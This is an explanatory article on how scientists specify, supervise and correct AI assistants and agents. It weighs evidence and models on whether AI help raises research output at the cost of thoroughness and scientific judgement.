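# How researchers direct AI tools, and what AI assistance does to scientific productivity and judgement

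## What it means to direct an AI tool in research

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, analyse data, draft papers and, increasingly, carry out whole research projects. Most of this use now involves large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text and produce text or code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Anthropic, which develops Claude, surveyed 1,260 researchers for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research.

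Researchers disagree about how far they can direct, monitor and correct AI tools, and about whether using them produces more science, better science or only more papers. Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms. A physicist who checks one calculation with a chatbot and a biologist who leaves a program to analyse a genome overnight may both report that they "use AI".

### Specialised models, assistants and agents

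A specialised model does one scientific job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It earned DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel prize in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. A biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein, and afterwards decides whether to trust the predicted shape or test it in the laboratory. The biologist has little to direct in between, because the developers fixed the task when they trained the model. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, counted more than 2,600 specialised models across the disciplines. They found that scientists use these models mostly for predictions, generated data and classifications, and use language models for general analysis, coding and work on manuscripts.

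An AI assistant is a general-purpose language model that answers requests one exchange at a time, with a person reading each answer. The researcher chooses how to word each request and what material to include, and can then accept the answer, ask again or stop. Researchers can ask for many kinds of help. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) lists debugging code, cleaning and merging datasets, working through derivations and finding references among the common research uses of ChatGPT.

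An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as code and web search. In Claude Science, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a coordinating agent starts specialist sub-agents for individual tasks, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the result goes back to the user (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). The researcher controls the goal, the data and computers that the agent may use, and the condition on which it should stop. Claude Science also drafts a plan, asks before it uses new resources, and lets the user revoke a decision before it submits a computing job, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Science, Anthropic's new AI tool built for researchers?* Boris Cherny, who created the programming agent Claude Code, no longer writes individual prompts. Buntz quotes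 him as saying, "My job is to write loops," meaning small systems that keep an agent working until it meets a defined condition.

The categories overlap. The same language model can power both an assistant and an agent, and OpenAI describes workflows in chemistry and biology where a general model plans the work and a specialised one makes the predictions. How much a person delegates also varies from session to session. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions on Claude Science, against 23.7% on ordinary Claude. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of tasks people bring to each product. Agents are still much less common than assistants. Only 20% of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey had adopted coding agents.

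### Specifying, supervising and correcting

Directing an AI tool involves several activities. Specifying means stating what the tool should do and what would count as success. Supervising means watching the work as it happens, or inspecting it afterwards, closely enough to notice errors. Correcting means redirecting the tool or repairing its output after noticing an error. A researcher who hands over a whole task and judges only the result has delegated it.

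Suppose a public-health researcher has a spreadsheet of 400 patients, 200 of whom joined a walking programme, and wants to know whether the programme lowered blood pressure after six months. Some patients appear twice, some never came back for the second measurement, and one clinic typed 999 wherever it had no reading.

Suppose the researcher asks an AI tool to clean the file and report whether the programme works. This request doesn't specify which of two duplicate rows to keep, what to do about patients who never returned, or which comparison would answer the question. The tool will still produce an answer. One common choice is to delete every patient without a second reading. If the people who dropped out were those whose health had worsened, the remaining walkers will be unusually healthy, and the programme will appear to have a benefit that never existed. The code still runs, so no error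 message reveals the problem.

An instruction to "find a significant effect" would be worse, since it defines success as a particular result. A tool can run fifty versions of an analysis in minutes. With fifty independent tests at the conventional 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Versions of a single analysis overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be high. A researcher can write a sounder specification by fixing in advance how to treat duplicates and missing readings, naming one main comparison and stating what result would count against the programme.

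Researchers can't always specify so much beforehand. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz argues that most of science differs from mathematics, where a person can state a problem fully and check the answer absolutely. Researchers often learn what they should have asked for only when they see the first results, so they have to catch what the specification missed while supervising the tool.

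The 999s show how supervision can fail. The real readings of the 200 patients who did not walk average 130, but five 999s among them raise that average to about 152, which makes the walking programme look very effective. A researcher who reads only the summary has no reason to be suspicious, because 152 is a believable blood pressure, whereas a plot of the raw values would show five points far from the rest. A researcher using an assistant may well see the values before asking for an average, but when an agent does the analysis, that step can be in the middle of a long record of completed work.

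Makers of research agents try to keep that record readable. In *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026), Anthropic promises an auditable history for every output. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, an early user, told Mackenzie in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the tool gives much more information about where each fact in a literature review came from. It still made occasional mistakes, and the researchers had to check the reviews carefully. Such a record makes supervision possible, but someone who knows the subject has to read it. NDTV Profit reports that Schwartz can judge Claude's claims in physics but admits to simply agreeing with it in unfamiliar fields. A reviewer agent can do part of the checking, but in the blood-pressure example it might correctly confirm that the average of 152 follows from the numbers in the column and still miss the actual problem.

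Correction can go wrong even after the researcher has spotted the 999s. The tool may repair the table but leave a chart it drew from the old data unchanged. If an agent has already built ten further steps on the faulty average, the researcher has to find and rerun all of them. The remedies depend on the kind of tool. A person can ask an assistant to redo a step or can edit an agent's code directly, and for this purpose Claude Science displays a figure next to the code that produced it. With a specialised model, the user can do little beyond changing the input, trying another model or running an experiment.

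Anthropic's public statements about how much of this work people should hand over have shifted. In January 2026 Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads the company's life-sciences work, advised customers against letting Claude "run open-loop", which would cut them out of the process. By June, Buntz reports, his colleague Zubair Jandali was telling an audience that "Claude can run the work". Both were speaking at product events, so the change is better evidence of what the company wants to sell than of what researchers can safely delegate.

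### Output, quality and research judgement

Output is the amount of research produced, which studies usually measure by counting papers. By that measure, the faulty blood-pressure study would count as much as a correct one if a journal accepted it. Quality is whether the research is sound and whether it matters. Research judgement is a researcher's ability to choose worthwhile questions, weigh evidence and tell sound work from unsound. A tool could raise output without changing quality. It could also improve researchers' current papers while giving them less practice in the judgement they will need for later ones.

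The physicist Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations and, with a group of collaborators, reported 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) says that the connections Claude found to other fields were often correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. An ecologist predicted that colleagues would be indifferent to one finding, then helped turn it into a better model. The original calculation was sound, but it took the judgement of someone who knew the field to give ecologists a reason to care about it.

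Many researchers seem to make a similar distinction about their own discipline. In the survey of social scientists, 88% rated AI's effect on their own paper output above 5 on a 10-point scale, but 70% were more optimistic about their own productivity than about AI's effect on the social sciences as a whole. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that the survey team suspects respondents worry about overloaded peer review and a turn towards cautious, incremental work. Other measures capture none of these outcomes. Codreanu and colleagues, for instance, report hours saved, and the value of those hours depends on how scientists use them.

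### Comparing users with non-users

Anthropic found that social scientists who use coding agents post more working papers than those who do not. The study was observational, so it does not establish that the agents produce the extra papers. It compared people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and the two groups differ in other ways. The Decoder reports that 39% of economists had adopted coding agents, against 4% of education researchers, and that use was far higher among doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers than among professors. Economists also have a long habit of circulating working papers. Having more papers may even lead researchers to adopt agents, since a researcher with several papers under way has the most reason to learn a new tool.

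The difficulty can be put as a sum:

observed gap = effect of the tool on its users + gap that would exist without the tool

Suppose researchers who adopt an AI agent would have written three papers a year without it, everyone else writes two, and the agent adds half a paper. A survey would show adopters writing 3.5 papers and everyone else writing 2, but AI would account for only half a paper of that 1.5-paper gap. Analysts can account for differences they have measured, such as field or rank, by comparing economists only with economists or professors only with professors. Ambition and talent are harder to account for because they are difficult to measure.

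A randomised experiment assigns the AI help by chance. If a coin toss decides which of 400 volunteers receive an agent, ambitious and talented people should be spread about equally across both groups. The second term in the sum is then zero on average, and if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the experimenters can attribute the difference to the offer of the tool. This conclusion is strong but limited, because experiments tend to use short tasks and willing participants, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Observational studies can follow thousands of people through years of real work, so they are useful for learning who uses AI and for what, even where they cannot establish its effect.

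Surveying the same people twice can still leave cause and effect unclear. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their well-being in March 2026 and questioned 624 of them again in September. Those who felt in control of their AI use tended to report higher life satisfaction. But the researchers warned that well-being might shape AI use, AI use might shape well-being, or "something else shapes both" (quoted in Anews, *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds*, 2026). The same caution applies to a survey of scientists and their papers.

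### What scientists use AI for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, is one of the most detailed descriptions of everyday use. It covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, some 129,000 in Claude's general interface and 78,000 in Claude Code. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model read each transcript and keep only labels for whether the session was scientific research and, if so, its field and task. They compared each activity's share of sessions with its estimated share of the time scientists spend on research, excluding teaching, peer review and other duties. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean account of the report.

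| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists use Claude a good deal for analysis and writing, but relatively little for gathering data or generating hypotheses. Drafting manuscripts was the largest single task in both products. Yet when Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, they ranked ideas and hypotheses first in importance for research results, and data gathering second. Anthropic's explanations, as summarised by EconoTimes, are that gathering data often means physical work, that ideas may come up in sessions labelled as something else, and that some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or think current AI is weak at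 this. The session counts cannot show which of these explanations is right, so they do not show that scientists are deliberately keeping the choice of question for themselves.

Use also varies by field. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounts for 11.9% of the Claude sessions and 32.7% of those in Claude Code. Chemistry and medicine, where people spend long hours at the bench or with patients, have a smaller share of sessions than of researchers. Park adds that tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's AI capability ratings had a share of use two to four times their share of research time, while those in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, had hardly any use.

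These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic tested its labelling on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, and the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. Park notes that the main correlations barely changed when the researchers kept only high-confidence labels, which is reassuring for the broad categories. But a language model also helped to build the list of scientific tasks, and the capability ratings rely on another set of model judgements. Counting sessions also gives a quick question the same weight as an afternoon's analysis.

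Anthropic is also studying its own product, and has a commercial interest in showing that scientists find it useful. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of scientists' messages to ChatGPT. Outside researchers can rarely examine either company's usage records. Anthropic's main sample covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out researchers who use Claude through a university or company account, as well as everyone who uses a competitor's model. Most of the surveyed scientists were already active AI users in the life and health sciences. Anthropic's data are therefore good evidence of what its customers ask Claude to do, but much weaker evidence about scientists in general. The report's scenarios for faster research rest on further assumptions about costs and automation, and its session labels don't show whether the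 analysis in a session was correct.

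## The case for adopting AI as a research instrument

Scientists already use AI heavily for analysis and writing. Supporters argue that universities, funders and journals should accept it as an ordinary research instrument, much as they accept statistical software. Some of these supporters sell AI, including OpenAI. *Speeding Up Science* presents the company's models as the basis for "the next great scientific instrument", which it says would fit decades of discovery into a few years. The more detailed case comes largely from academics, and it does not depend on AI making discoveries by itself. They argue that papers take less time to produce with AI, that scientists put the time they save back into research, and that AI gives more people access to expert feedback and fluent English.

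### Cheaper papers

In a January 2026 article for ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch describe academic publishing as a market with high fixed costs, which are costs a producer has to pay before selling anything, however much it then sells. To produce a paper, somebody has to read the literature, gather and clean data, run the analysis, and write and edit the text. Much of this takes specialised skill, such as statistics or fluent academic English.

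Research may also be taking more effort than it used to. OpenAI argues that each generation of researchers has more to learn before reaching the frontier, and that larger teams spend more effort on grant proposals, compliance and coordination. It cites an estimate that the regular doubling of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Filimonovic and colleagues argue that the costs matter because they affect who gets to publish. For decades, meeting these costs required a well-funded university, senior mentors or a large grant. They see AI as a different form of research capital, "democratized, currently inexpensive, and available to nearly anyone with an internet connection".

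Suppose a researcher in Seoul and another in Cambridge each have 400 hours to turn the same idea into a paper. Reading, coding and analysis take each of them 300 hours. Writing the paper in English takes the Cambridge researcher 60 hours and the Seoul researcher 140, so only the Cambridge researcher finishes. If AI halves the writing time, it saves the Cambridge researcher 30 hours and the Seoul researcher 70. Their totals fall to 330 and 370 hours, and both can finish.

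So if the argument is right, researchers who are early in their careers or whose languages are very different from English should gain the most. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025), the study behind the article, reports this pattern, along with a large rise in the number of papers and little change in the average prestige of the journals that accept them.

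Scientists do seem to use AI for many of the tasks on the list. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), reading and acquiring knowledge made up more than 35% of research requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, and writing and communication more than 30%. A survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that researchers use AI more for the tasks that take most of their time. Data gathering is an exception, since scientists use Claude relatively little for it. AI may therefore reduce the work behind a paper much less in fields where people spend months collecting samples or recruiting patients.

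The argument also depends on the extra papers being worth reading. When papers take less effort to produce, authors finish projects they would previously have dropped, and Filimonovic and colleagues accept that these projects may be weaker on average. If the effort mostly stopped people from writing up weak ideas, reducing it will lead to more weak papers. But if it mostly held back people with poor English or no mentor, the papers they didn't write could be as good as the published ones. The Seoul paper is as good as its rival only because both researchers in the example have the same idea.

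Journal prestige can't fully settle the matter. The ProMarket article itself mentions the concern that referees may not yet know all the ways AI can compromise a paper.

### Feedback and fluent English

Papers usually get better when somebody criticises the draft. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, argue that science depends on such feedback but that access to it is very unequal. Researchers in elite networks get steady criticism from colleagues, while those who are early in their careers, outside the English-speaking world or at poorly funded institutions may get very little. Some ideas therefore remain underdeveloped, though they may be as promising as those that improve through discussion.

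A language model can comment on any number of drafts, including those by authors with no useful contacts. Wang and colleagues treat this feedback as something an institution can provide, so that authors don't have to learn to write prompts for it themselves. In 2024 they randomly chose thousands of preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) and emailed the authors a private link to comments on their own paper, with suggested titles and a grammar check. The recipients revised their papers slightly more often than authors who received nothing, and the effect was clearest among those with less experience or standing.

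The Decoder reported that Kevin Weil, as head of OpenAI for Science, said a scientist can always find a collaborator in one adjacent field but would struggle to find a thousand collaborators in all the fields that might matter. On this view, even a well-connected professor lacks most of the expert advice that could be relevant.

The argument about English is similar. Filimonovic and colleagues say that awkward style affects how reviewers receive an idea, although it has little to do with the idea's quality. AI can remove much of the disadvantage this creates. If every paper reads fluently, they expect journals to give more weight to novelty and solid data. Native speakers would lose an advantage, which supporters count as a benefit.

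All this assumes that the feedback improves the work. Wang and colleagues measured whether authors revised, but a revision can leave a paper no better or make it worse. They also acknowledge critics' concerns that AI comments may be generic or wrong, and that good criticism often relies on tacit knowledge of what counts as rigorous in a field. These concerns are a particular problem for the equal-access argument, because a researcher with no senior colleague to read a draft also has nobody to point out the AI's mistakes. Still, imperfect comments may well be better than no feedback at all, which is often that researcher's only alternative.

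Helping with English requires less of an AI tool, because the author already knows what the paper should mean. But an author who writes English poorly may not notice when the tool has changed a claim while polishing a sentence.

### Time for more research

Only 45% of researchers surveyed by the publisher Elsevier felt they had enough time for research, as Evans (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts grant applications, ethics proposals and activity reports among researchers' most time-consuming and least rewarding duties, and argues that AI can shorten them. Physics professors interviewed for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) hoped AI would take over "boring tasks" and leave them more time for research, students and course design.

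In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week from using AI and putting most of that time back into research. Seven hours a week comes to about 320 hours over a 46-week working year, or eight forty-hour weeks. Codreanu and colleagues also discuss the possibility that AI is an "invention of a method of invention", economists' term for a technology that helps people make further inventions. Such a technology could make productivity grow faster for a long time, whereas an ordinary labour-saving tool would give it a single boost.

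But putting time back into research is not the same as doing better research. Filimonovic and colleagues set out the difference with a model that treats research as the division of a fixed amount of time. In a simplified version, a researcher with T hours completes n papers, each of which takes w hours of writing and r hours of everything else:

T = n(w + r)

Suppose a researcher has 1,200 hours, and each paper takes 100 hours of writing and 300 hours of other work. The researcher can complete three papers. If AI halves the writing time, the researcher can keep the other work at 300 hours per paper and complete about 3.4 papers, or stay at three papers and spend 350 hours on the substance of each. A survey would record either choice as time reinvested in research. Filimonovic and colleagues conclude that theory can't determine how researchers will divide the saved time between these uses,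 so only evidence about their papers can show it.

The reported hours may also leave out some of the time spent checking AI output. Three of the physics professors had tried AI for literature reviews, mostly with poor results, because checking the output took longer than doing the review from scratch. Half of the interviewees had used it to produce figures, usually by having it write plotting code, and found it very useful. One likely reason is that a bad plot is often easier to spot than a paper missing from a review.

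There is less evidence so far that AI relieves scientists of paperwork. Research administration made up less than 2% of the ChatGPT research requests in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, although some grant applications may have counted as writing.

Even real time savings may not lead to more discoveries. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a good deal of time spent verifying AI output and a drift towards safer questions. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, an AI tool that helps it produce fifty will mainly lengthen the backlog, unless it also helps the scientists choose the best ten.

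### The precedent of earlier tools

Supporters often add that researchers distrusted earlier instruments too, and that each one later became ordinary. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument that calculators did not end mathematical reasoning, spell-checkers did not end literacy, and statistical software did not end quantitative judgement. Filimonovic and colleagues instead argue that researchers can work out norms for AI, as they did for using statistical software and later for sharing data and registering study plans in advance.

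The historical claim still needs testing. People mostly remember the tools that succeeded, so a list of familiar tools will make success look inevitable. A fair test would compare what critics predicted with what happened, and would include tools that researchers abandoned. A tool can also become ordinary even though some objections to it were correct.

Castellacci and colleagues doubt the comparison with calculators. A calculator carries out a narrow procedure and leaves the user to understand the problem, whereas AI can do the reading, writing and analysis through which doctoral students learn to be researchers. They are also less encouraged than Filimonovic and colleagues by how researchers have adopted new norms. Researchers still follow data-sharing rules inconsistently, and few outside experimental psychology register their plans in advance.

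### Where researchers disagree

Castellacci and colleagues' paper grew out of a roundtable at the IMT School for Advanced Studies in Lucca, Italy, in April 2026. The participants, mainly economists and scholars of innovation, debated a motion that the benefits of generative AI in research outweigh its risks and that academia's existing self-regulation can manage those risks. They voted ten to six in favour before the debate and nine to eight afterwards. Those who changed their minds still accepted the benefits but no longer thought self-regulation was enough.

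The votes show that a person can agree that AI lowers costs, makes feedback more widely available and saves time, and still reject the motion. They are too few, and the group too unrepresentative, to show how common either position is among scientists. The table summarizes the paper's account of the disagreement.

| Subject | Case for AI | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Cheaper reading and analysis could reverse a decline in research productivity | Papers and citations increase without similar gains in novelty or breakthroughs |
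| Choosing researchers | If the work is better, its origin is secondary | Past papers become a poor guide to a candidate's future ability |
| Workload | Researchers have more time for conceptual work | Checking creates new tasks, and expectations rise along with output |
| Doctoral training | Skills adapted to earlier tools | Students hand over the tasks that would have taught them |
| Equality | Lower language and drafting costs let more people compete | Rich countries and a few companies control the data, computing power and models |
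| Rules | Major publishers issued disclosure requirements within months in 2023 | Few authors comply, because disclosure can count against them |

Many scientists who already use AI expect it to speed up research. In the survey by Liao and colleagues at OpenAI, 98% of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. Researchers who want to use AI often want rules for it too. Castellacci and colleagues cite a survey of 6,215 researchers in which 85% wanted regulatory guidance and 70% named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to adoption.

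The two groups of academics agree on more than the vote might suggest, since both want researchers to disclose their use of AI. Filimonovic and colleagues oppose bans, which they think would drive AI use underground and make it impossible to tell researchers who want help with English from those who generate misleading papers. They propose that each article include a short standard statement of whether and how its authors used AI. Castellacci and colleagues doubt that authors will volunteer this information. They cite findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of language models, and that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn of AI help. They therefore want mandatory statements, with more detail about riskier uses, such as statistical analysis, than about language editing.

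These differences reflect a disagreement about what universities are for. Castellacci and colleagues describe an output-maximising view, on which scientific institutions exist to produce knowledge and it hardly matters how a person or machine produced it. Its defenders contrast science with chess, where computer help is cheating because the game tests unaided reasoning. Castellacci and colleagues instead adopt the capacity-development view, on which institutions also train researchers and certify their expertise. For example, a hiring committee reads a candidate's papers partly to predict what the candidate will be able to do next.

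Castellacci and colleagues say that evidence cannot settle the choice between these views. It can still narrow the disagreement. Even someone who cares only about output has to consider the next twenty years of it, which will depend on what today's doctoral students learn. If students who rely on AI are as good at judging research as their predecessors, the objection about training becomes much weaker. If they are worse, people who want to maximise output would also have a reason to limit what students delegate to AI.

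## The case that AI brings more papers and weaker judgement

Scientists who use AI say they put most of the time it saves back into research. Critics doubt that this will improve individual studies, and they worry that researchers who rely on AI will think they understand more than they do. Language models still invent references and misreport findings, but the critics' two most developed arguments are about what could happen even if AI did its tasks well.

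### Why saved time may go into the next paper

Filimonovic and colleagues concluded that theory can't determine whether researchers will use saved time to write more papers or to improve each one. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, get a more definite answer by adding the assumption that researchers try to gain as much scientific value per unit of time as possible over a long series of projects. Their mathematical model also assumes that AI saves time, costs almost nothing and adds no errors, as its keenest supporters hope.

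Each project begins with a discovery phase of length s, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, runs the first experiments and learns the project's value, v. The researcher then either drops the project and gains nothing, or develops it for a time t = a + b. The time a goes to work that any publishable paper requires, such as making figures, proofreading and submitting the manuscript. The time b goes to optional refinement, such as follow-up experiments or deeper statistical analysis.

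The finished paper is worth v × u(t), where v is the project's possible value and u(t) is thoroughness, the share of that value the researcher has realised after working for time t. Thoroughness stays at zero until the required work is done. It then climbs towards 1, with each extra week adding less than the week before.

The researcher's long-run rate of gain, λ, is the average value of a project divided by the average time it takes:

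λ = E[v·u(t)] / (s + E[t])

E stands for the average over all projects, including dropped ones, which have a development time of zero. λ is also the opportunity cost of time, because it is what the researcher could expect to gain by working on other projects instead. The researcher should therefore stop refining a paper once further work would add value more slowly than λ. If u′(t) is the rate at which thoroughness is rising, that point comes when:

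v·u′(t) = λ

Duede and colleagues adapted this rule from research on how animals forage. A bird picks berries more slowly as a bush empties. It gets the most berries by leaving when its rate there falls to the average for the whole area, including the time spent flying between bushes. If the bushes are closer together, that average is higher and the bird should leave each one sooner. AI that makes it quicker to get from one paper to the next gives a researcher the same reason to move on sooner.

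### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher's projects would each be worth 100 points if fully developed. Discovery takes eight weeks, required work takes another eight, and b weeks of refinement yield b/(b + 4) of a project's full value. The researcher gains the most points per week by refining each project for √(4 × (s + a)) weeks, where s + a is the 16 weeks of discovery and required work. This comes to eight weeks of refinement, so each paper takes 24 weeks and is worth about 67 points, or 2.8 points a week.

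Now suppose AI cuts the required work to one week. The researcher now gains the most points per week by spending only six weeks on refinement. Each paper then takes 15 weeks and is worth 60 points, or four points a week. Putting all seven saved weeks into refinement would raise each paper to 79 points, but would raise the weekly gain only to 3.3. The table compares these choices over 120 weeks and adds a case where AI instead makes refinement four times as fast.

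| Situation | Weeks of refinement per paper | Papers | Points per paper | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 5 | 67 | 333 |
| Less required work, all saved time spent on refinement | 15 | 5 | 79 | 395 |
| Less required work, researcher maximises total value | 6 | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Faster refinement, researcher maximises total value | 4 | 6 | 80 | 480 |

The third row shows what Duede and colleagues mean when they predict that scientists will "do more, less well". Two more weeks on a paper would still improve it, but using that time to start the next one is worth more to the researcher.

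### What would reverse the prediction

Thoroughness falls in two of the three cases that Duede and colleagues analyse. If AI shortens discovery, researchers refine each paper less but become choosier about which projects to develop, because finding another takes less time. If AI shortens the required work, they refine less and also publish weaker projects that they would previously have dropped. If AI speeds up refinement, papers become more thorough, because each hour of refinement achieves more and this outweighs the increased value of spending that time on other projects. In the table's last row, each paper is more thorough than it was without AI, although the researcher spends half as long refining it.

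The model contains no data on how scientists behave, so two cases out of three doesn't mean a two-in-three chance. AI may well speed up all the phases. If it made every phase twice as fast, the model would predict twice as many papers, each as thorough as before, because only the timescale would change. The gloomy prediction therefore requires AI to speed up refinement less than the work around it. Scientists' current use of AI doesn't clearly fit either case. Formatting a bibliography is required work, but scientists use AI heavily for data analysis, which can include refinement, such as testing whether a result holds under different statistical assumptions.

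Less thorough papers needn't be worse on average either. When discovery gets faster, researchers drop more of their weak projects, which could make up for developing the rest less. In the model, only a cut in required work makes the average paper clearly worse, because researchers then publish weaker projects and develop each one less.

In all three cases, the researcher's total gain per week rises. According to 李's *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks that more output may be worth some loss of polish, and points out that researchers remain free to refine their work. The example supports Gans's view, since eight rougher papers are worth 480 points in total and five careful ones only 395.

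To show that science loses overall, critics have to add something the model leaves out. They could count the work that papers create for other people. Eight papers worth 60 points and six worth 80 have the same total value, but the eight need more referees and take longer to read. Critics could also count the harm that rough papers can do. In the model, an unrefined paper has little value, but never negative value. In practice, the skipped follow-up experiment might have shown that the finding was false, and other laboratories may spend years building on that finding.

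Researchers also discover flaws in their own ideas by refining them. If they do less refining, they may get less practice in telling sound work from unsound, though it takes experiments to find out whether AI users lose this skill.

### Illusions of understanding

The researcher in the model always knows how thorough a paper is. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI can make real researchers misjudge this. Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, is also one of the four people behind the model. They reviewed what scientists hoped AI would do and described four roles:

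- As an Oracle, AI searches, evaluates and summarises the literature, and suggests hypotheses.
- As a Surrogate, it generates data that would be hard or expensive to collect, for instance by simulating people who answer a survey.
- As a Quant, it analyses datasets too large or complex for people to handle.
- As an Arbiter, it judges papers and grant proposals, or predicts which findings other laboratories will be able to repeat.

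Adopting AI in one role increases the demand for it in others. Large simulated datasets need a Quant to analyse them, and the resulting papers need Arbiters to review them and Oracles to summarise them.

Messeri and Crockett think scientists are especially likely to trust AI in these roles. In experiments, people trusted it more when a task seemed objective, when they wanted to avoid human bias, and when they had a heavy workload. Research often meets all three conditions. People also mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. Those who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own understanding, and so did students who answered test questions with AI help.

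They derive three illusions from this. People with the illusion of explanatory depth think they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a model might predict harvests from satellite images with 97% accuracy without revealing whether rainfall, soil or farmers' choices cause good harvests. An agronomist who treats the prediction as an explanation may recommend a change that has no effect.

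Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers across a field believe they are exploring every hypothesis they could test, when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. In either case, researchers overlook the influence of the AI's developers and training data. For example, a simulated survey may reproduce the opinions of people who write a lot online and miss other people's.

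### How a field can explore less while producing more

Messeri and Crockett compare the danger to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole harvest exposed to one disease. They call the result a scientific monoculture. It can form unintentionally. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers used questionnaires more and direct measures of behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

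Suppose a field has 100 hypotheses worth testing, 40 of which suit AI because the relevant data are already digital. Fifty laboratories each test two hypotheses a year and together cover all 100. With AI, each laboratory can test six, but it chooses all six from the 40 that suit AI. The field now runs 300 tests a year instead of 100, yet 60 hypotheses go untested. No single laboratory would notice this from its own work, and the growing literature would make the field look more adventurous. There is some evidence of such narrowing. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 41 million papers associated AI with a smaller collective range of research.

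Researchers who use the same tool can also make the same mistakes. Developers of a program that identifies emotions in photographs must decide which emotions to include and which faces count as angry. Messeri and Crockett point out that building such tools can involve dozens or hundreds of judgements, which later users rarely see. If ten teams use the same program and get the same result, their agreement may reflect the developers' choices more than anything about human emotion.

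Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when scientists use AI for emails, or for code they could have written themselves with enough time. They also recommend teams whose members have different backgrounds and training. But they think a monoculture could form even if every user were competent, because AI's advantages would draw users towards the same questions.

Messeri and Crockett's evidence is stronger for the illusion of depth than for the other two. The experiments show that people overestimate their knowledge, but many tested internet users or students, and Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether scientific expertise protects against such illusions. Their account of how whole fields narrow is a prediction, which they illustrate mainly with earlier methods. They wrote before AI agents were common in research, but expected the risks to persist as the technology improved,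 and perhaps to grow as it became more convincingly human. Better models would certainly make fewer mistakes. They could also make more kinds of question convenient to study, which would weaken the argument about breadth.

### Can people and AI correct the errors?

Defenders of AI in research say that relying on it isn't unusually dangerous, because scientists already rely on colleagues whose work they can't fully check. In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), a debate between four groups of researchers, Eric Schulz's group argues that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Messeri and Crockett would answer that human collaborators bring different training and experiences, while thousands of laboratories may consult the same few models.

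Stuart's philosophical paper *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* treats one kind of understanding as a matter of skill. Stuart doubts that current or near-future algorithms have this understanding, but argues that they can increase ours when we use them to improve our skills. On this view, a student who asks AI to find gaps in a proof and then learns to spot similar gaps unaided gains understanding, while one who only asks for the finished proof may not. Stuart's view is compatible with Messeri and Crockett's warning, but it makes the danger depend on how people use AI.

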